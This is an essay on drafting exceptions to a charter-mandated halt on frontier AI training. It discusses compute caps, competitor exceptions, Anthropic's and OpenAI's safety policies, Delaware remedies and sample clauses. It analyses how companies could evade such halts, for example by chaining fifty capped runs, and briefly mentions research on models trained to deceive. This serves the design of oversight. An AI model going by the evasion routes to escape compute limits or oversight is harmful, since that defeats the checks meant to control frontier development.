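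### The research provisions in MIRI's draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superhuman AI, has drafted a treaty with an exception for safety work. The text appears on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book by two of the institute's leaders. No government has adopted the treaty.

Article IV bans any training run above 10²⁴ operations and any post-training run above 10²³. Countries must report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations to an international agency, the ISIA, before the runs begin. Smaller runs need no approval. The agency's Executive Council can authorize "specific carveouts" by a two-thirds vote for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving cars and medical technology. A carveout may permit runs above 10²⁴ operations under the agency's supervision.

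The treaty lets the agency check a training run itself instead of relying on the researcher's description. Each report must include the training code and an estimate of the computing needed, and the agency's staff can examine the data. They can also ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if they see worrying capabilities. The order can cover a whole "class of training runs", so a developer could not avoid it by starting a similar run under a different name.

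A charter could copy much of this by giving an outside monitor the same access. The vote is harder to copy because a company has no council of rival states that would be suspicious of one another's requests, and two-thirds of its own board might want the same run.

Under the treaty, a developer may go ahead if the ISIA does not respond to a report within 30 days, although the agency can extend the deadline by giving notice. This keeps a slow bureaucracy from blocking harmless work. A charter needs more care with this rule, because a monitor with two employees and a backlog would end up approving technical proposals it had never read. Treating silence as a refusal would be safer during a halt, and the charter could require the company to pay for enough staff to answer promptly.

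### Four ways to limit the exception

A drafter who wants to allow some research can limit its purpose, approve particular projects, cap the computing power, or restrict what the company does with the finished model, but each limit has a different weakness.

| Limit | Example | How a company could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | "for purposes of safety research" | Add a safety question to a run it already wanted |
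| Approved projects | "listed in Schedule A or approved by the Monitor" | Describe a project so broadly that it covers the next product |
| Compute cap | "using no more than 10²⁶ operations" | Split a large run into many small ones |
| Ban on using the result | "provided that the Corporation does not deploy or further train the resulting model" | Keep the lessons and apply them after Release |

A purpose limit is easy to write and leaves researchers free to follow unexpected results, but it works only if someone independent compares the training run with its stated purpose. The International Court of Justice made this kind of comparison when it ruled against Japan's whaling program JARPA II, and much of the evidence came from the program's own research plan. A charter could make such evidence easier to find by requiring, before training, a written plan that states the research question, the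 size of the run and why a smaller run would not answer the question.

A list of approved projects is stricter because a stockholder can check whether a training run is on it. But if the list is part of the charter, adding a project takes a stockholder vote, and nobody can know years in advance which experiments a particular danger will require. If the board keeps the list, it can exempt the company's next model by adding it, much as it could if it had the power to define covered training. Letting an outside monitor add projects is a reasonable compromise.

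A compute cap is the easiest limit to measure. A company knows, within a small margin, how many operations a training run will use, and a monitor can check that number against computing records. However, the cap does not restrict what a model learns during the run, and its wording can leave a large gap.

### Fifty permitted runs

Suppose the halt covers runs above 10²⁷ operations, and the exception allows "any safety research run of up to 10²⁶ operations". The company trains a model with 10²⁶ operations. It then starts a second run of the same size from the weights that the first one produced, and a third from the second. After fifty runs, the total is:

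50 × 10²⁶ = 5 × 10²⁷ operations

The model's total training is five times the halt's threshold, although no single run used more than a tenth of that threshold. The total reaches the threshold on the tenth run and passes it on the eleventh. Splitting the training this way takes little extra work, because engineers already save a model's weights at intervals during a long run and can restart from them.

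The company did not need the exception, since a run of 10²⁶ operations is already below the threshold. The exception may also weaken the halt. If a stockholder argued that fifty linked runs are one run, citing Lamb's ruling on ThoughtWorks's relabelled budgets, the company could use the exception to reply that the charter expressly permits each of the fifty.

Counting operations by model instead of by run would fix this. The cap would then apply to all the operations used to train a model, including those used to train any earlier model whose weights it started from. The second run in the example would already exceed a cap of 10²⁶ operations.

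A company could still train a new model on the outputs of an old one, which passes on much of the old model's ability without reusing its weights. The count should therefore include the operations used to train any model that supplied a substantial part of the training data. "Substantial" would need a numerical definition, for the same reasons that "material" does.

Fifty unconnected runs would not produce a very large model, but together they could show the company how to train its next one more efficiently, which is probably part of what Anthropic meant by making up some of its delay. Only a limit on the total operations across all runs would stop this. If the exception allowed 10²⁷ operations for the whole halt, the company could do ten runs of 10²⁶ and would have to choose the ones that mattered most for safety.

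Policy writers disagree about how much to rely on computing limits. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei is open to limits on the computing power companies use for research, but prefers blocking models that lack adequate safeguards because that rewards companies for building safer technology. Lifland's group sees more promise in computing limits. One practical advantage of using a computing limit for a research exception is that nobody has to agree on which safeguards are adequate.

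Any fixed cap will also become less effective over time, because better methods let a company get more from the same computing power, and some improvements need little extra training. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that laws built around the scale of pretraining could miss gains from other methods, such as having a model reason at length before it answers. MIRI's separate, lower limit for post-training partly addresses this. A charter could go further and let the monitor lower the cap, but never raise it.

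Restricting the use of the finished model more directly reduces the company's motive to disguise a product as an experiment. The company has much less reason to do so if it may not sell the model, use it in its own capabilities research or train it further. The ban on further training would also stop the chain of fifty runs at the second run. Most honest experiments would lose nothing. The researchers in the hidden-objective study, for example, had no wish to sell a model they had trained to deceive people.

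A ban on selling a research model does not erase what the company learned from it or prevent someone from stealing the weights. A model trained to test the limits of biological knowledge is still dangerous for as long as its weights exist. The exception should require the company to keep such weights on isolated computers and delete them when the monitor agrees that the research is finished.

Repairs to a model already on sale need a separate rule, because a repair is useless if customers never receive it. The charter could let the company deploy the retrained model once the monitor confirms that the model fixes the stated defect and performs no better than the old version on the tests that triggered the halt.

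## Exceptions that apply when competitors keep training

A charter halt binds only the company that adopts it, so its rivals can keep training. An exception for rivals ends the halt, or keeps it from starting, based on what a competitor trains. In the specimen clause, the blank might read "except while a competitor is training a comparable model without comparable safeguards". OpenAI and Anthropic have both included terms like this in their safety policies.

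### The argument for the exception, and the reply

Suppose a careful developer leads a careless one by six months. An evaluator finds that the careful developer's newest model can help someone build a biological weapon, so the developer halts training for a year. Halfway through the halt, the careless developer catches up and starts selling an equally dangerous model with no safeguards. The halt has not kept the danger from the public, and the careless developer is about to take the lead.

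Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), its voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies "would set the pace" and the careful ones could no longer do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

The argument for lifting a halt because a rival is careless is strongest when the rival's model is already on sale, because a second model then adds less danger. If the rival is still training, the company that lifts its halt might be the first to finish a dangerous model. If the halt began because someone stole the company's weights, the rival's carelessness doesn't make the company's next weights any safer from theft. The argument also assumes that the halted company is more careful than its rival, and its directors will nearly always believe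 that it is.

The best reply is that rivals are always training, so the halt would never apply. The exception needs only one careless competitor. Suppose there are five, and each independently has an 80% chance of having comparable safeguards. The chance that at least one does not is:

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

The company could then use the exception about two-thirds of the time, even though each rival is probably careful. The problem gets worse if the rivals adopt the same exception, since each company can justify its training by pointing to the others. If they all halted on the same day, none could use the exception, but no company has a reason to halt first.

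This reply is a clearer objection to the broad wording above than to a competitor exception in general, because an exception that applied only after a rival had released a dangerous model would be much harder to invoke.

### OpenAI's clauses on rivals

In its 2018 Charter, which is a mission statement and not a certificate of incorporation, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

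This promise is the reverse of a rival exception, because a rival's progress would have made OpenAI stop. But OpenAI would still have had to judge the rival, by forecasting its chances and deciding whether it was safety-conscious. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements. Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI would no longer step aside in this way. If the promise had been in the certificate of incorporation, OpenAI would have needed a stockholder vote to drop it.

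OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks from its models, has a clause much closer to a rival exception. OpenAI announced it in April 2025. If another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", OpenAI "may adjust our requirements". Before doing so, it would:

- rigorously confirm that the risks had actually changed;
- publicly acknowledge the adjustment;
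- assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm; and
- still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it came out. In 2026 OpenAI wrote that the framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

This clause is fairly narrow. A release is public, so anyone can check whether it happened, and OpenAI may only adjust its requirements, not drop them. However, OpenAI decides whether it has met each condition, and the conditions don't restore the old requirements if the rival withdraws its system. The clause concerns safeguards, whereas an exception to a halt would permit new training.

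### How Anthropic's pause commitment changed

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in September 2023. PC Gamer quotes Anthropic as saying that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures fall behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (effective 14 May 2025) still described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

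Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 24 February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, earlier versions committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. The new version dropped that pledge. Semafor reports that one executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations alone.

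In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought it appropriate. Any company has that freedom without a policy, so the clarification creates no duty to halt.

The current version of Anthropic's policy, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. In its appendix on competitors, Anthropic commits to delaying development in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research.

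In one case, Anthropic has such a model, or is about to have one, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". It will then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead".

In the other case, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. Anthropic will then delay until its protections match theirs, as far as it can tell.

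Neither commitment covers a single careless rival close behind Anthropic, so the policy does not require a delay in that case. This gap has the same effect as a rival exception. Anthropic can also keep training when it is unsure about its rivals, because it has to stop only if it has clear or strong evidence about them. By contrast, a charter halt with a rival exception would normally forbid training unless the exception applied.

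The wording also makes the first delay easier to end than to start. Starting it takes "clear evidence" that no rival is close, but Anthropic can end it once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. A rumour about a competitor's next model might be enough to change that belief.

The first commitment may matter soon. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold for automating research. Anthropic based this on what it expects from future models. According to a document dated the day before, its newest released model had not met the threshold. If a highly capable model is imminent, Anthropic has to consider whether any rival is close to one, and it would probably struggle to find clear evidence that none is. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had lost ground to OpenAI and others in the third quarter of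 2026.

The policy adds a check on arguments about rivals. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the danger that other companies' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. But Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, points out that outside investors can enforce the trust's agreement only if they have held at least 10% of a defined set of votes for a year. The board can also change the whole policy without a stockholder vote after consulting the trust.

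### Anthropic's position on stopping alone

Anthropic has supported a joint pause by many developers, proposing in June 2026 that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Shumaker's *Anthropic's Call for a Global AI Pause* notes that it did not commit to halting by itself. A meaningful pause would need well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop under the same conditions, with rules that others could verify.

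Mowshowitz reads the S-1 that Anthropic filed on 26 October as taking the same position, except that the company would accept embedded evaluators (outside testers with access like an employee's) unilaterally. He also reads the filing as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. A board that believed this could easily justify using an exception that applies when rivals keep training.

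In a November essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build AI first. The pretraining delay he announced in the same essay shows that Anthropic will slow down alone when it chooses to. He also wrote that if Anthropic came to believe it could not build AI safely, "we would stop". That promise depends entirely on the company's judgment, while a charter halt would be useful precisely when an evaluator disagreed with that judgment.

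### How a court might apply the exception

If the charter had no exception for competitors that keep training, a company that broke the halt probably could not use its competitors' conduct as a defence. Similarly, in *AB Stable*, the seller's changes were not excused by the fact that other hotels had made similar ones.

Under the broad wording, "except while a competitor is training a comparable model without comparable safeguards", the parties would probably first dispute who counts as "a competitor". Read literally, the term could cover a start-up, a foreign military laboratory or a group adapting a downloadable model. "Comparable model" should exclude the smallest of these, but it could refer to computing power, test scores or the customers a model attracts. A company could even help create the rival by licensing its technology to a partner that then trains carelessly. "Comparable safeguards"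 is just as hard to define, and Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what good risk assessment and mitigation look like.

Proving that a competitor is still training would be a bigger problem. Companies announce their releases but can keep training runs secret, and Anthropic has argued that training is easier to conceal than missile silos. A stockholder could ask the court to order a rival to produce documents, but the rival would object that they contained trade secrets, and the court might not have power over a foreign developer.

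Even an outsider with generous access may be unable to settle what a developer can do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used extensive private data from Anthropic to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by 15 July, though Anthropic had concluded that they had not. Zinner reports that the threshold was a doubling of the pace of progress, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

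A competitor would have had much less evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Anthropic also warned in its October filing that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its own development until afterwards, so it is unlikely to judge a rival's progress any better.

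With evidence this poor, the burden of proof could decide the case. If the company bore it, the company would need good evidence that at least one competitor was training a comparable model without comparable safeguards. A stockholder who bore it would have to show that no competitor anywhere was doing so. The redemption cases leave some doubt about which side would bear the burden in a Delaware court.

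An exception that depends on the board's belief would avoid most of these disputes, but it would defeat the halt. The court would ask only whether the directors honestly thought that a rival was training carelessly, and the rival's secrecy would make it hard to prove that they knew otherwise.

A competitor might also stop training. If the exception applies "while" a competitor trains, the halt should then resume, and the word "continue" in the specimen clause would forbid the company to finish a run already under way. If the charter instead says that the halt "shall cease to apply if a competitor trains", the company can argue that a single run by any competitor ended the halt permanently. Lamb's ruling on ThoughtWorks suggests that a Delaware judge would enforce a clear time limit, but the ruling is less useful where the charter has none.

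### Public facts and private estimates

A company might be two months into its halt when a newspaper quotes unnamed employees of a rival, who say their employer is training a larger model and has cut its safety testing. The rival refuses to comment.

| Training is allowed while... | What a court would examine | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| a competitor named in the charter has on sale a model that an independent evaluator has publicly found to cross the halt's threshold without listed safeguards | The sale and the evaluator's finding | No training |
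| a competitor "is training a comparable model without comparable safeguards" | Whatever evidence about the rival the parties can get | Uncertain, and perhaps decided by the burden of proof |
| the Board "believes in good faith that the Corporation has no significant lead" | The directors' honesty | Training |

Under the public-fact version, a company has to wait for its rival's release before it resumes training. Because training can take months, the company may already be far behind by then. Someone who supports the exception because a careless developer might take the lead will object that this is too late. But the belief version would let the company resume because of one newspaper story, even if the story were wrong.

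An independent evaluator could reduce the delay by reporting on a rival's model before release. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk at Anthropic, even though it had to withhold much of the evidence, so a charter could rely on a similar published conclusion. But the rival would have to give the evaluator access, and a careless company is probably the least likely to agree. If the charter treated a refusal as proof of poor safeguards, any secretive competitor could end the halt by refusing access.

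## How to word an exception so that the halt stays mandatory

An exception for binding orders or small research runs permits little training on paper. To keep it that narrow in practice, the charter must also specify who has to prove that the exception applies, who must be told about a run before it starts, and when the permission ends. These terms matter most when the directors badly want to train, because that is when they are least likely to read the exception narrowly.

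### Who has to prove that the exception applies

If the charter doesn't mention the burden of proof, a stockholder has a good argument that the company bears it. In the Delaware case *AB Stable*, Laster applied the general rule that a party relying on an exception to a contract must prove the facts that bring it within the exception. The hotel seller therefore had to prove its claim that other contracts and legal duties had obliged it to depart from its past practice. A developer that claimed that an agency's order required a training run would be in much the same position.

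Laster also considered which side would otherwise have to prove a negative. This is another reason to put the burden of proof on the company when it relies on a rival exception.

The charter should expressly state who bears the burden of proof, because *AB Stable* concerned a sale contract and the redemption cases put the burden on the stockholder. Laster noted that parties to a contract may allocate the burden themselves. A charter could probably do the same, and could also raise the standard of proof from "more likely than not" to "clear and convincing evidence". *Totta* should not prevent this, because the clause in that case protected directors from claims of disloyalty, while this term makes the company's defence harder.

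The burden of proof does little if the exception depends on the board's good-faith determination, because the minutes of one meeting may be enough to meet it.

### Certificate, notice and outside approval

The charter should require a senior officer to sign a certificate before training starts. The certificate should state which exception applies, the specific facts that justify it, the planned run and its end date. Repeating the wording of the exception should not be enough. The charter should then let the company defend the run only on the grounds in the certificate. Otherwise, a company that trained for another reason could later tell a judge that the run had been safety research.

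Advance notice gives someone time to object. Anthropic's charter has required it for a different kind of decision. According to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a LessWrong post, the company had to give its Long-Term Benefit Trust five calendar days to intervene before selling or transferring stock with at least half the voting power.

Five days' notice would be too short for an exception to a training halt. A Delaware company has five business days to answer a stockholder's request for records before the stockholder can sue for them, so the training run could begin before the company had to reply. Thirty days would be more useful. Some binding orders will leave less time, and the company should then give as much notice as the order allows.

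For exceptions that leave room for judgment, the charter should require approval from someone outside management as well as notice, because notice alone doesn't stop a run. Anthropic's trust might fill that role, but a charter would first have to give it the power to approve or refuse training runs.

An outside approver's independence depends on the rules for replacing or overruling it. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's October filing that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes an earlier statement by Anthropic that large enough supermajorities of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. If stockholders can change an approver's powers during a halt, its refusal may only delay the training run until they do so.

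If the only approver resigns, the company may argue that it cannot need an approval nobody can give. The charter should say that the run stays forbidden until a new approver takes office, and someone other than the board should fill the vacancy. A board vacancy can also shift power. loops found that under Anthropic's pre-offering charter, the chief executive could usually break a tied board vote, and one of the seven seats was empty at the time.

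### Expiry, scope and the return of the halt

A research exception should end on a fixed date, such as 90 days after the run begins. Any renewal should require a new certificate and a new approval, and the charter should limit the exception's total length. An exception for binding orders has to last as long as the order does, because the company must obey the order for that whole time.

The words "to the extent" mean that an exception permits only as much training as the ground for it requires. The certificate can also cap that training by specifying the model, the data and the number of operations, and it should include the reason a smaller run would not be enough.

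When the exception ends, the company may have a training run three-quarters finished and want to complete it. The charter should say that the halt applies again at once and give the company a short deadline, perhaps 24 hours, to stop. The company would still have the partly trained model, so the charter also has to forbid using it.

### Who can sue

Section 124 of Delaware's corporation statute describes three kinds of lawsuit over an act that a company had no power to take. A stockholder can sue the company to stop the act. The company can sue its directors for the resulting loss, or stockholders can bring that claim on its behalf in a derivative suit. The state's Attorney General can sue to stop the unauthorized business or dissolve the company.

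*Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority v. Volgenau* (Vice Chancellor Noble, 2012) shows what can happen to a stockholder who doesn't stop an act in time. The transit authority (SEPTA), a stockholder in the company SRA, claimed that SRA's charter required equal payments to all common stockholders in a merger, but that SRA's alleged controller, Ernst Volgenau, had received something different. SEPTA dropped its attempt to block the merger, which then closed.

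Noble held that SEPTA could no longer challenge the merger's validity, but SEPTA could still sue the directors for approving a merger that broke the charter. He did not decide which duty such an approval would breach, but he compared it to causing a company to break the law, which courts usually treat as disloyalty.

A stockholder enforcing a halt could be worse off than SEPTA. Noble thought direct claims against directors would rarely be available outside the sale of a company, because an unauthorized act in ordinary operations usually harms the company itself. The stockholder would then have to bring a derivative suit, and any damages would go to the company that did the forbidden training.

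It is unclear whether section 124 covers a training halt. Its purpose was to stop companies and their customers from escaping contracts by arguing that the company lacked the power to make them. A court might treat a halt as a limit on the company's power, or as a promise in the charter that stockholders can enforce like a contract. Either way, a stockholder should be able to ask for an injunction before the training run finishes.

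Stockholders may have little reason to ask, because a forbidden run could raise the value of their shares. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Amazon and Google, which also sell Anthropic computing power, hold non-voting Class N shares in the company. Neither would gain much from making Anthropic use less computing power.

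Stockholders of a public benefit corporation might face another obstacle, because they can sue over the directors' duty to balance interests only if they own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. This threshold should not apply to a lawsuit about a separate charter term that forbids training, and drafters can state this in the charter.

The company could issue one share of a special class, with no economic rights, to the Monitor, an outside body that checks whether the company is obeying the halt. Anthropic's trust already holds a share of this kind. As a stockholder, the Monitor could sue under section 124 for an injunction to enforce the halt, which it could not do if it were only a contractor. The charter should also require the company to pay the Monitor's reasonable legal costs.

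The company could not easily take these rights away. Section 242 of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* requires the holders of a class of shares to approve any amendment that adversely changes the class's special rights, and the Monitor would hold the whole class.

The Attorney General can sue without owning shares and could act for people outside the company, but such suits are rare. The Court of Chancery considered one in 1954, over the conduct of a segregationist nonprofit incorporated in Delaware (*Young v. National Ass'n for Advance. of White People*). A charter cannot make the Attorney General sue, but it can require the company to send her every certificate. She may be more closely involved where a charity controls the company, because her office oversees charities. That is partly why Delaware's Attorney General reviewed OpenAI's restructuring in 2025.

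### Getting the company's records

Anyone who wants to challenge a run first has to find out about it. Section 220 of the corporation statute lets stockholders inspect records for a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing. Amendments in 2025 narrowed what they can normally get to a list that includes board minutes and the materials that directors received, but usually not the engineers' emails.

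A drafter can use this list by requiring the company to give its board the certificate and the supporting evidence. Those documents then become board materials, which a stockholder can request. This does not help if the company trains without a certificate and leaves the training run out of its board materials.

The Monitor therefore needs wider access than an ordinary stockholder. Computing logs may be the most useful records, because the Monitor can tell from them that a large run is under way, whatever the company calls it. The charter should also give the Monitor the training plan and code, and let it interview the engineers. In return, the Monitor would have to keep trade secrets confidential, except when it needs to show them to a judge.

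### Stopping a run before it finishes

Damages are a poor remedy when a company violates a required halt, because the people it endangers have no claim under the charter. An injunction is more useful because it can stop the training.

A Delaware judge deciding whether to grant a preliminary injunction considers whether the plaintiff will probably win, whether delay would cause irreparable harm, and which side would suffer more. The second factor is hard for a stockholder to show, since the danger may fall almost entirely on other people. A statement of irreparable harm in the charter, like the one in the *Martin Marietta* agreements, would help. But *Martin Marietta* involved two companies protecting their own interests, so it is weaker support for a stockholder who wants to protect the public.

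A court may also require a stockholder who seeks an injunction to post a bond to cover the company's losses if the injunction proves to have been wrongly granted. For a developer with tens of billions of dollars in yearly commitments, the bond could be more than any ordinary stockholder could afford, which would prevent the injunction. The charter should waive the company's right to ask for a bond, although a judge might still insist on some security.

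The run may also be part of a customer contract. Section 124 lets a court stop the company from performing such a contract if everyone who signed it is a party to the case. The text in FindLaw's *Effect of lack of corporate capacity or power; ultra vires* rules out compensation for expected profits. A customer could recover some of its losses, but the company could not defeat the halt by pointing to the customer's expected profits.

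Even a fast court may not rule until the training run is over. In *Martin Marietta*, about five months passed between the first complaint and the trial court's ruling, long enough for a four-month training run to finish. A preliminary injunction can come sooner, but the stockholder has to seek it with less evidence.

The charter can deal with this by requiring that, if the Monitor sues during the notice period, the company wait to begin the run until the judge has ruled on a preliminary injunction. If every stockholder had this power, the owner of a single share could delay an urgent run for weeks. Requiring a minimum holding could exclude almost everyone. Anthropic's public offering raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and sold only part of the company, so 1% of the whole would have cost more than $800 million.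 The better compromise seems to be giving the automatic delay only to the Monitor and letting other stockholders ask the judge for one.

The charter also needs a rule for a training run that finishes despite the halt. *Martin Marietta* gives some support for restricting what the company does with the result. The bidder in that case complained that the trial court had turned its confidentiality agreements into a standstill agreement, which is a promise not to attempt a takeover. As Richards, Layton & Finger explain, the Delaware Supreme Court rejected this argument and let the four-month ban on the bid stand. A judge might similarly bar a developer from selling a model it trained in breach of a halt. If the charter expressly forbids selling or using such a model, the company has much less to gain from finishing before the court rules.

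### A loose clause and a tight clause

The following loose clause lists four plausible reasons for training and leaves all of them to the board:

> After a Trigger Event the Corporation shall not begin or continue a Covered Training Run until Release, except a run that the Board determines in good faith to be advisable (a) in response to a government request, (b) to protect the Corporation's financial condition, (c) for safety research, or (d) in light of a competitor's activities.

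The tight clause has only two exceptions. "Class M" is the single share that the Monitor holds.

> 1. After a Trigger Event the Corporation shall not begin or continue a Covered Training Run until Release, except to the extent that:
>
> (a) the run is required by a final written order that binds the Corporation and that the Corporation did not request, encourage or agree to; or
>
> (b) the run is safety research that the Monitor has approved in writing, and the resulting model receives no more than 10²⁶ operations of training after the Trigger Event, counting such training of any model whose weights or outputs it builds on.
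>
> 2. At least 30 days before the run begins, or as early as an order under 1(a) allows, the chief executive shall send the Board and the Monitor a signed certificate stating the exception, the supporting facts, the planned run, its end date, and why less training would not suffice.
>
> 3. Permission under 1(a) ends when the order no longer requires the run. Permission under 1(b) ends after 90 days and does not renew automatically. The Monitor may approve one further period of 90 days on a new certificate.
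>
> 4. When permission ends, the halt applies again and the Corporation shall stop the run within 24 hours. Until Release it shall not sell, deploy or otherwise use any model trained in breach of this Article, or any model trained under 1(b) except for the approved research. It shall use a model trained under 1(a) only as the order requires.
>
> 5. The Corporation must prove by clear and convincing evidence that an exception applies, and may rely only on the grounds in its certificate.
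>
> 6. The Monitor, as holder of the Class M share, or any other stockholder may sue to enforce this Article. A breach causes irreparable harm, and the Corporation waives any bond. If the Monitor sues before a run begins, the run shall not begin until the Court of Chancery rules on a preliminary injunction, unless the law requires an earlier start.
>
> 7. Any amendment of this Article or its definitions, whether by merger or otherwise, requires two-thirds of the votes of the outstanding stock.

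The research cap counts only training after the Trigger Event, so researchers can fine-tune an existing model whose earlier training used more than 10²⁶ operations. The cap still prevents the chain of fifty permitted runs.

Under the charter's definitions, release should depend on a finding by the Monitor or another outside evaluator, and the board should have no power to change what counts as a Covered Training Run.

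### Four cases

Suppose a halt is in force because an evaluator found that a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Four things then happen:

- A Pentagon official phones the chief executive and asks for a stronger model.
- Lenders warn that the company will go bankrupt in four months unless it has a new model to sell.
- A research team proposes a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations to study deception. The company's planned product is the same size.
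- A rival launches a more capable model.

The table assumes that a stockholder challenges a run in each case. Under the tight clause, the stockholder at first has to show only that the company has begun a covered run or is about to begin one.

| Case | Clause | Who decides whether the exception applies | What the challenger must prove | Does training proceed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone call | Loose | The board | That the directors did not honestly think the run advisable | Yes |
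| Phone call | Tight | The court | Nothing more; the company must prove that a binding order requires the run | No |
| Bankruptcy warning | Loose | The board | That the directors' stated concern about money was dishonest | Yes |
| Bankruptcy warning | Tight | Nobody; there is no such exception | Nothing more | No, unless stockholders amend the charter |
| Large "safety" run | Loose | The board | That the directors did not honestly regard it as safety research or think it advisable | Probably yes |
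| Large "safety" run | Tight | The Monitor, but only up to the cap | Nothing more; the company must prove approval and compliance with the cap | No |
| Rival's launch | Loose | The board | That the directors did not honestly think the launch made training advisable | Yes |
| Rival's launch | Tight | Nobody; there is no such exception | Nothing more | No, unless stockholders amend the charter |

Under the loose clause, the company may have to prove that its board made the required determination, but the minutes should usually be enough. The stockholder would then need evidence of bad faith. The large research run is the easiest of the four to challenge because its size matches the planned product.

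The tight clause would still allow a smaller experiment on deception if the Monitor approved it. It would also let the company obey a court order to retrain a model that revealed patients' records, as long as the company had not sought the order.

The phone call could become harder to judge if the official followed it with a binding order. The company would have to prove that it had not requested or encouraged the order. Courts are reluctant to make anyone prove a negative, so a judge might accept sworn statements from the chief executive and the official. The Monitor would need access to their earlier messages to test those statements.

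### What the tight clause costs

Tight wording can forbid training that almost everyone wants. Suppose a computer worm is shutting down payment systems across several countries, and people cannot buy food. Existing models have failed to stop it, but the company's engineers are confident that a model trained for two weeks on the worm's code could find a way. The Monitor, the government and most stockholders want the company to begin that day, but no law allows an official to order it. The tight clause forbids the run because it isn't research into AI safety.

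The best argument for the loose clause is that it would let the company start at once. Under the tight clause, the directors could either wait or break the charter and hope that no judge would stop them. A judge might well refuse an injunction in such an emergency. But the directors would have knowingly broken the charter, and Noble's comparison of that with breaking the law suggests that they could face a claim of disloyalty.

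A drafter could add an emergency exception that allows one run of up to 30 days if the Monitor and a second outside body both approve it. This would probably have helped with the worm. But it is still an override, and officials, customers and the company would press the approvers to use it in less serious cases. Two bodies that the company cannot replace during a halt should resist this pressure better than its own directors, but they may take too long to agree.

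### Amending the charter instead

A charter amendment can deal with an unforeseen emergency without a broad exception already in place. Open Casebook explains that the board has to propose the amendment, because stockholders cannot start one themselves.

Under the Delaware Code, holders of a majority of the outstanding voting power must then approve the amendment, along with a majority of any class entitled to a separate vote. Not voting has the same effect as voting no. If holders of 30% of the voting power do not vote, the amendment needs about 71% of the votes cast to pass.

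At Anthropic, the founders' 50.1% of the general vote would meet the ordinary majority needed to amend the charter, unless the charter required more. If a majority of the founders could not agree, their single Class F share would be voted in the same proportions as the public's Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg. The Class F share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days, so the people who can amend the charter may change.

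With a two-thirds requirement, the founders would need another 16.6 percentage points of the total vote, about a third of the Class A votes. They own some Class A shares themselves, so they would need less than that from other shareholders. Section 242 prevents a lower vote from repealing a higher voting requirement.

The amendment rule should also mention mergers. Otherwise, a company could merge with its own subsidiary and adopt a new charter without the halt. In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), the Delaware Supreme Court held that preferred stockholders could vote on a merger that would remove their charter rights, because their charter covered changes "by merger, consolidation or otherwise". The tight clause therefore uses similar words.

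Even a two-thirds vote requirement may not keep a halt in place for long. If the company faces bankruptcy or is losing customers to a rival, stockholders may be as eager as the directors to resume training. The requirement does force the board to explain its reasons in public and persuade people outside the boardroom. A drafter who wants more protection could also require the Monitor's consent to any amendment, but then a mistake by that one outside body might cause the company to fail.

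Amending the charter also takes time, realistically several weeks, because Delaware requires at least ten days' notice of the stockholder meeting and a listed company must also prepare and file voting materials. In the worm emergency, the board could propose an amendment that permits only the two-week run and leaves the rest of the halt in force. It should start the process immediately and reserve the right to abandon the amendment, in case someone else stops the worm first. Section 242 allows the company to do this even after stockholders have approved the amendment, as long as it has not taken effect.
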